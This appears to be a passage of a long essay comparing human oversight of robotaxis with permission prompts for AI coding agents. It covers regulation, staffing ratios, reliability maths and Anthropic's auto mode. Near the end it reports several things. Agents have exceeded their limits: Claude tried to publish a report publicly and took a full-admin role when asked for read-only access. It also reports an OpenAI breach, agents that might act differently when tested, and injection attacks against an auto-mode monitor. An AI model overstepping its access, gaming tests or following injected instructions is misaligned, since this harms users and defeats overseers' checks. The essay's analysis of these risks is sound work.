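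The two arguments for the mandate imply different conditions for ending it. If a driver is there to prevent crashes, a sufficiently good safety record could justify removing them. If the mandate also exists to protect drivers' livelihoods, a safer truck makes the problem worse, because it makes drivers easier to replace. Lawmakers could deal with job losses separately, for example by paying for retraining, and then make the mandate depend only on safety. A bill that combines the two aims leaves companies unsure what they would have to prove for the mandate to end.

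Older laws can require a human almost by accident. Bitkom points to German road rules that assume a driver who can set out a warning triangle, guide a reversing vehicle or give first aid after a crash. A legislature that allows an empty vehicle still has to decide who does these jobs, and sometimes it will choose a person at the roadside.

### One person for three cars

The German ordinance's requirements for supervisors and vehicle keepers do not limit how many vehicles one person may cover. China's Ministry of Transport did set a limit for fully autonomous taxis in trial guidelines issued in December 2023. These taxis could use remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government agreed, with at least one person for every three vehicles. The guidelines required trucks, in principle, to keep a safety officer on board.

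At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 remote staff on duty instead of about 70. At the $30 hourly wage used earlier, the cost would rise from 70 cents to $10 per vehicle-hour, or from about 88 cents to $12.60 per paid trip. That is still two-thirds less than paying a driver in every car, but the increase could make a robotaxi service unprofitable.

The extra people would be useful in an emergency. The 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blackout area would have had about 276 people to answer their requests for help. But on an ordinary day most of those people would be idle, and under a fixed ratio, a company that made its cars need less help would still have to provide as many people per car.

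A regulator could instead relax the ratio in steps, say from one person for every three cars to one for every ten and then one for every 40. Each step would depend on how quickly staff answered requests, including during a simulated power cut. The number of staff required per car would fall as the fleet improved, but not to zero, and the rule wouldn't depend on a company's promise to hire enough people.

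### What the European AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, its general rule on human oversight, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who may receive public benefits. An agent that ranked job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but a coding agent used to build an ordinary website normally would not.

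Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under the Act, they should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How strict the measures must be depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

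Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve every action. A company could let an agent shortlist applicants while a trained employee monitors it, overrules it when necessary and can stop it. In Koopman's terms, the role Article 14 creates is mostly that of a supervisor, and awareness of automation bias is unlikely by itself to make people good at it.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where decisions are especially risky and need human approval. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive the second confirmation in some police, border and asylum work.

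The human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no expiry date and no exemption for systems that perform well. But the European Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The requirement would then end for every system with that use, regardless of how well each one performs.

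The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the listed uses. They will now apply to listed uses from December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Agents may do much more of this work by then. Companies will have chosen their approval steps before they know what the law means by effective oversight, and some may have to bring back a human they had removed.

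Some US requirements are narrower. A California law in force since 2025 allows health insurers to use AI when reviewing requests for treatment, but a licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 7, which would have prevented employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Both measures require a human for a particular type of decision, so they would apply to a software agent without lawmakers having to define an agent.

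### Requirements that no test can end

Some people would keep a human in certain decisions even if the machine made fewer mistakes, most clearly the decision to kill. US Defense Department policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

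One argument for these positions is that someone must be morally and legally answerable for taking a life. Another is that a machine cannot recognise the worth of the person it kills. If either argument is right, an error rate below 1 in 10,000 does not remove the objection. Opponents reply that a more accurate weapon could spare civilians, and that refusing to use it would sacrifice real people to a principle. The disagreement is about values, so the rule of three cannot settle it.

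If an officer has ten seconds to approve a target and no independent information, their approval mainly gives investigators someone to blame. People who want a human decision for its own sake should therefore care about time, training and the freedom to refuse at least as much as people who only want fewer accidents.

European data protection law applies a less strict version of the principle. A machine may make certain decisions with legal or similarly serious effects without a human, but the person affected can demand that a human review the case and can contest the result. This takes much less work than reviewing every case, but it does not help when the decision cannot be reversed or the person never learns about it.

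### Which designs would suit software agents?

Each of these designs could apply to agents in some form, though their costs differ greatly. The figures below use the earlier assumptions of $90 an hour for a programmer and 20 seconds for each approval.

| Legal design | Version for a software agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval when the machine would break a rule (Germany) | A trained person decides when the automated check refuses an action | Waiting, especially overnight |
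| Permits in stages (California) | The agent gains permission for one kind of action at a time | New tests whenever the model or its tools change |
| Fixed staffing ratio (China) | One person for every three agents | $30 per agent-hour |
| Ability to oversee and stop (Article 14) | Logs, a stop control and a trained overseer | Staff time, with a risk that nobody is really watching |
| Human decision on principle | A person makes certain decisions about people's rights or lives | A cost that remains however good the agent becomes |
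| Power to restore the human (California) | An authority can order approval steps back for one kind of action | Keeping people ready to do the job |

The German design looks inexpensive for AI agents. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewing agent refused seven. If a person spent two minutes on each refusal, the work would take 14 minutes and cost $21. Asking a person about all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, at 20 seconds each, would take four hours and cost $360. But the German design depends on the vehicle detecting that it is about to break a rule. Traffic rules are public and mostly explicit, while an agent's limits may depend on what its user meant by "clean up".

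The German law's other features would help here. A law could require an agent to explain the proposed action, supply the evidence needed to judge it, and log approvals and refusals. A qualified person could make better use of that information than whichever user was at the keyboard. Small businesses could find this expensive, so a law might require it only for actions that could seriously harm outsiders.

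Issuing permits in stages would produce better evidence, but software changes quickly. Germany already requires official approval for changes to an approved autonomous vehicle, and Bitkom warns that requiring it for every software update would take vehicles out of service for long periods. It proposes sorting updates by how much they affect the approved functions. For AI agents, a new colour scheme clearly should not require new tests, but a new model probably should. Without largely automated tests, a developer that releases a model every few weeks would always be waiting for a permit.

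A staffing ratio seems a poor fit for AI agents because one agent may need an answer once a week and another every minute, and a company could avoid the rule by making one agent do the work of three. A limit on waiting time, or on how many requests one person answers in an hour, would address the problem more directly.

Lawmakers could easily give a regulator the power to restore human approval, at least for products like Claude Code that still have a manual mode. The regulator would need reports of serious incidents, authority to act on them, and a law requiring developers to keep a mode with human approval. It could then require approval for deleting customer databases, for example, without requiring it for the agent's other work.

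Restoring human approval is useful only if the people giving it are good at it. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, the company already had trained specialists who could take the wheel. A software company told to bring back human approval might have only its old permission prompt and users who haven't read one in a year. The law would have to specify a better check, and companies would have to practise using it before they needed it.

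## Is robotics a leading indicator for software agents?

Robotics is a leading indicator for software agents only if it changes first, and for reasons that also apply to agents. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and was an early member of OpenAI, thinks self-driving cars are a good guide to software agents and expects agents to develop similarly slowly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the main objections to this view with him in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

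### The march of nines

Karpathy traces self-driving demonstrations back to 1986, when a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself. In about 2014, he took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of the cars that became Waymo's. He thought a product was very close, but it took many more years.

Karpathy explains this as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three. He says each nine takes the same amount of work, so an impressive demonstration at 90% may be only a small part of the job. Each new nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, which makes the rest harder to find. Engineers see ten failures in 100 trials at 90%, but need 10,000 trials to see as many at 99.9%.

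Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each paid trip, including the empty miles between trips, and have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is one injury crash in about 150,000 trips, so by this measure Waymo has reached five nines of reliability (99.999%). It would have fewer nines if a trip also counted as a failure whenever the car needed an answer from a remote worker, but Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to calculate how many.

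A software agent doing a long task must be more reliable at each step than the task as a whole requires, because many steps can go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, all n steps succeed with probability p^n.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
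| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 99% of sessions with 200 actions each, an agent could fail only about once in 20,000 actions.

Real agents fit this pattern roughly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a research organisation that tests AI, estimates each model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data were consistent with a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's model gives these lengths:

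| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

From 90% reliability upwards, each extra nine (going from 90% to 99%, for example) divides the length of task an agent can complete by about ten. When Ord wrote, time horizons were doubling every seven months, so agents took about 23 months to gain a nine at any given task length. Karpathy estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. On these rough figures, agents were improving about as fast as Tesla's cars had.

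Ord's model is only approximate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's data, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts about three times. The lengths in the table may therefore be too long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

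But *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and found that their average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on tasks about four times as long, where the simple formula predicts about 34%. One of them, Qwen3 30B, scored 22%, below the predicted 33%.

Agents also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. According to METR, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and always failed at another third. A company could therefore make an agent more reliable without improving it, by keeping it away from the tasks it always fails. Robotaxi companies do something similar when they limit their cars to certain streets. With agents, the difficulty is knowing in advance which tasks to exclude.

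These nines measure how reliably an agent finishes its task, whereas a permission prompt is meant to prevent harm. An agent that fails to fix a bug has usually only wasted time, much like a car that pulls over safely. A company can stop asking for approval while its agents still fail often, provided the failures are mostly harmless or something else catches the harmful ones. Karpathy's argument is therefore more useful for predicting when agents will finish tasks reliably than when companies will remove approval steps.

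### Patel's objections

Patel first brought up the common explanation that self-driving took so long because a mistake can kill someone, while most software mistakes can't. He said human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to be that reliable.

Karpathy replied that the same standard should apply to some software. It needn't apply to "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write informal programs without checking them much, but a mistake in production code can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel added that agents work so many hours that even rare mistakes would be frequent. At 30 mph, 400,000 miles is about 13,000 hours of driving. A company running 1,000 agents around the clock would reach that total in 13 hours and have nearly two mistakes a day.

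Some users already vary how closely they supervise an agent depending on the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for routine jobs but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

The second objection was that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide with little extra work. Putting an agent to work in a new field might then be like moving a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that language models are more general, but he questioned how much work this saves, because they are still fallible and have many gaps.

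METR's evidence gives some support to both of them. It found that time horizons grew at similar rates across several fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Even results from one city may not carry over to another. Waymo's clear advantage over human drivers in Phoenix did not appear in the insurance institute's small Austin sample.

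Patel also pointed out that another robotaxi requires another car, while another copy of an agent costs little to run. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical and that he expected software to spread much faster. This considerably weakens the case for using the cars' timetable to forecast that of software agents.

He still thought the comparison useful for law, insurance and public acceptance, and asked what the equivalent of putting a cone on a Waymo would be. Protesters in San Francisco had found that a traffic cone on the bonnet immobilised a robotaxi. Hidden instructions on a web page may be the nearest equivalent for an agent, since they also let an outsider interfere with it easily.

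Karpathy said in an interview that robotaxi companies had moved the human workers out of passengers' sight rather than removing them, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo later reported about 70 human assistants for 3,000 cars, which suggests that most of the human work has been eliminated.

The point fits coding agents even less well. Auto mode has no hidden worker approving commands, only another AI model.

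### A decade for agents

In October 2025, Karpathy forecast that agents would take a decade to work as employees or interns. He said they "just don't work" because they couldn't remember what people had taught them or use a computer well enough. He called the estimate an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching AI predictions turn out right or wrong.

Agents have advanced quickly since then. Ajeya Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's estimate had risen from about five hours for one Claude model to about 12 hours for another released two and a half months later.

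The 12-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so in Ord's model the agent's 99% horizon could be anything from about five minutes to an hour. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

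Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this on a general capability index. If time horizons also grew twice as fast as when Ord wrote, agents would gain another nine of reliability in about one year instead of two.

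Results from ordinary work are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. The benchmarks imply that in September the best models could complete tasks nearly 27 hours long 80% of the time. For actual use, Naam estimates about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, as Naam discusses, but that probably doesn't explain all of a more than hundredfold difference.

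Epoch AI, another research organisation, ran a test similar to Karpathy's. It gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Karpathy's forecast has about nine years left to run, so it hasn't failed, though the speed of progress makes a full decade look long. But companies reduced approvals before agents met an employee's standard. Vorwerck writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase must come from removing the interruptions, so it is a poor measure of how much Claude has improved.

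### Which industry went first?

The difference in pace between robotics and software is much smaller when both are timed from when the public could first use the service. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and Waymo still staffs remote assistance. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and made auto mode the default for most subscribers about 18 months later. Software looks many times faster on those dates, but they compare the start of a research project with the launch of a product.

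| | Waymo's robotaxis | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch with a human check | December 2018 | February 2025 |
| Check no longer standard | October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area | August 2026, for most subscribers |
| Time between them | 22 months | 18 months |
| The human who answers requests | Still on duty | Replaced for most actions |

The largest difference in speed came before launch. Google took nine years to turn a project into a public service, while Anthropic built Claude Code on a language model that could already write programs. That supports Patel's point about general understanding. But software agents had a false start too. About a decade ago, Karpathy worked on web-browsing agents in OpenAI's Universe project, which he now thinks was far too early because the language models it needed didn't exist.

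The table also compares different jobs, because Waymo removed a supervisor and Anthropic removed an approver. Robots were barely ahead of software agents on approvals. In December 2025, days after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said it was refining its cars' confirmation requests at dark traffic lights. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview three months later and then went much further. A forecast based on Waymo's assistance desk of how long permission prompts would last would have been wrong within months.

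Nuro, a robot company, followed software's lead. Before auto mode existed, an engineer there built a substitute that sent each of Claude's pending actions to a small AI model. According to Vorwerck, the system approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a human on Slack, a workplace chat service. A remote assistance desk works in much the same way, with people handling only the difficult cases. The engineer shelved the project when auto mode arrived.

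Robotics companies have several more years of experience with what happens after the human leaves. Cruise's accident came in 2023, followed by Waymo's overloaded assistants and the partial loss of its freeway permission. No coding agent has yet publicly gone through anything comparable. On approvals, however, robotics companies may be the ones who can learn from software agents. Anthropic has measured how often people catch a dangerous command, and Waymo could test its assistants the same way by occasionally sending them a question whose answer it already knows.

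### Where the comparison is weakest

Unlike a car crash, most of a software agent's mistakes can be undone, which is a good reason to drop human approval sooner for much of its work. Leaks are an exception because they can't be undone. After a report failed to upload to one of Anthropic's internal drives, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it. Anthropic's severity scale gives leaking a company's entire source code a 10, the highest score. The cautious standards for cars are more appropriate for actions that could leak data than for editing a file.

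Consent is another reason for looser rules on private work. A programmer chooses to use a coding agent and usually risks their own files, whereas pedestrians never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi. That difference disappears when the agent's actions affect other people. Vorwerck reports that some customers already apply stricter rules in those cases. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, and the Nuro engineer, who uses auto mode for all coding, still checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out.

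Waymo needed a government permit to remove its drivers, but Anthropic didn't need one to change its default. The robotaxi timetable is therefore a poor forecast for software agents, because software companies can drop approval steps as soon as they want to. The public also sees less evidence, since these companies don't have to show a regulator anything first. That gives outsiders more reason to ask them for the kind of evidence that robotaxi companies have to produce.

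Software agents can usually stop safely while they wait for a person, which favours keeping human approval. A car that stops to wait for an answer can block an ambulance, but a waiting agent usually holds up only its own task. Human approval is therefore safer to use in software than on the road, except in cases such as a database migration paused partway. The pressure to remove it from software comes mainly from the delay, which is a weaker reason than danger to other people.

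A clean record is less reassuring for a software agent than for a self-driving car, because attackers can adapt to the agent, whereas a road junction doesn't change in response to the cars that cross it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, no attack using hidden instructions succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks switched off, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current one.

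In a separate test of auto mode's check, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate was 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. This is a real improvement but less than half a nine of reliability, since a full nine would require cutting the miss rate tenfold, to 1.2%.

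Correlated errors affect both industries, since one company's cars all run much the same software. Agents are more exposed, because copies of one model work for thousands of organisations at once, while a robotaxi company's faults are limited to its own fleet. A check built by the same developer may also share some of the agent's blind spots. However, Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which weakens the case for keeping a human to cover those blind spots.

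The last difference is the hardest to handle with driving statistics, which are based on the assumption that every failure is a mistake. An agent might also fail because it is pursuing an aim its user doesn't share. If it could recognise a test, it might behave well during the test and differently in real use, so 30,000 correct deletions in a sandbox would show very little.

There is some evidence that agents go beyond what anyone wanted. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to an OpenAI report on a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, during tests called ExploitGym. OpenAI published it among its misalignment reports, which cover behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. But when someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, which looks more like a careless way of doing the job than the pursuit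 of a separate aim.

This possibility is a reason to keep some check independent of the agent. It isn't a strong argument for the old permission prompt, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though nobody had disguised them.

### "Safer than the driver"

Supporters of auto mode also compare it to self-driving cars. Hightower (2026), who writes a newsletter on the software built around AI models, argues that many drivers wrongly believe they are safer than a self-driving system, and that developers make the same mistake about approving commands. A person asked to approve eight lines of dense code may well judge them less accurately than the classifier would.

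Waymo's crash record supports the first half of this argument, and Anthropic's experiment supports the second. But Waymo replaced the driver, while auto mode replaced the person who checked what Claude was about to do. An emergency braking system that outperforms a safety driver, as Volvo's did in simulations of the Tempe crash, would be a closer match to auto mode. Uber responded to that crash by strengthening both the braking and the human check.

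Sceptics cite self-driving cars to argue that AI will take longer than its developers expect. *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (Electrek, June 2025) reported Karpathy's warning that fully autonomous cars were not about to arrive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks once treated self-driving as a much lower bar than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, so a delay to cars implied a longer delay to general AI.

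That may be right about general AI, which should be able to drive, but not every kind of software has to wait until self-driving cars are widespread. Agents now program unattended overnight, while robotaxis still serve only some cities.

### Who has to change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how quickly the technology improves. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers as one example of people protecting the status quo.

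This view fits robotaxis well. A company can have a capable car and still need permits, agreements with emergency services and people to collect cars that get stuck. It fits the removal of permission prompts less well, because a new default can spread quickly when teams are reluctant to change their settings. Since August 2026, most teams that did nothing have lost their prompts.

Organisations still have to learn to use agents safely without the prompts, which takes longer than removing them. Garner Health, for example, built standard workflows and kept telemetry, a record of what the agents do. Its engineering manager told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry "would be very dangerous". A company with neither standard workflows nor telemetry can still get the same default.

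Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and more open-ended work. Nuro's overnight agents do the first kind, since they try to improve a score that shows whether each change helped. When Kapoor and colleagues ran early tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. If the gap persists, people may stop approving individual actions in both kinds of work but keep reviewing results for much longer where they can't be checked with a score.
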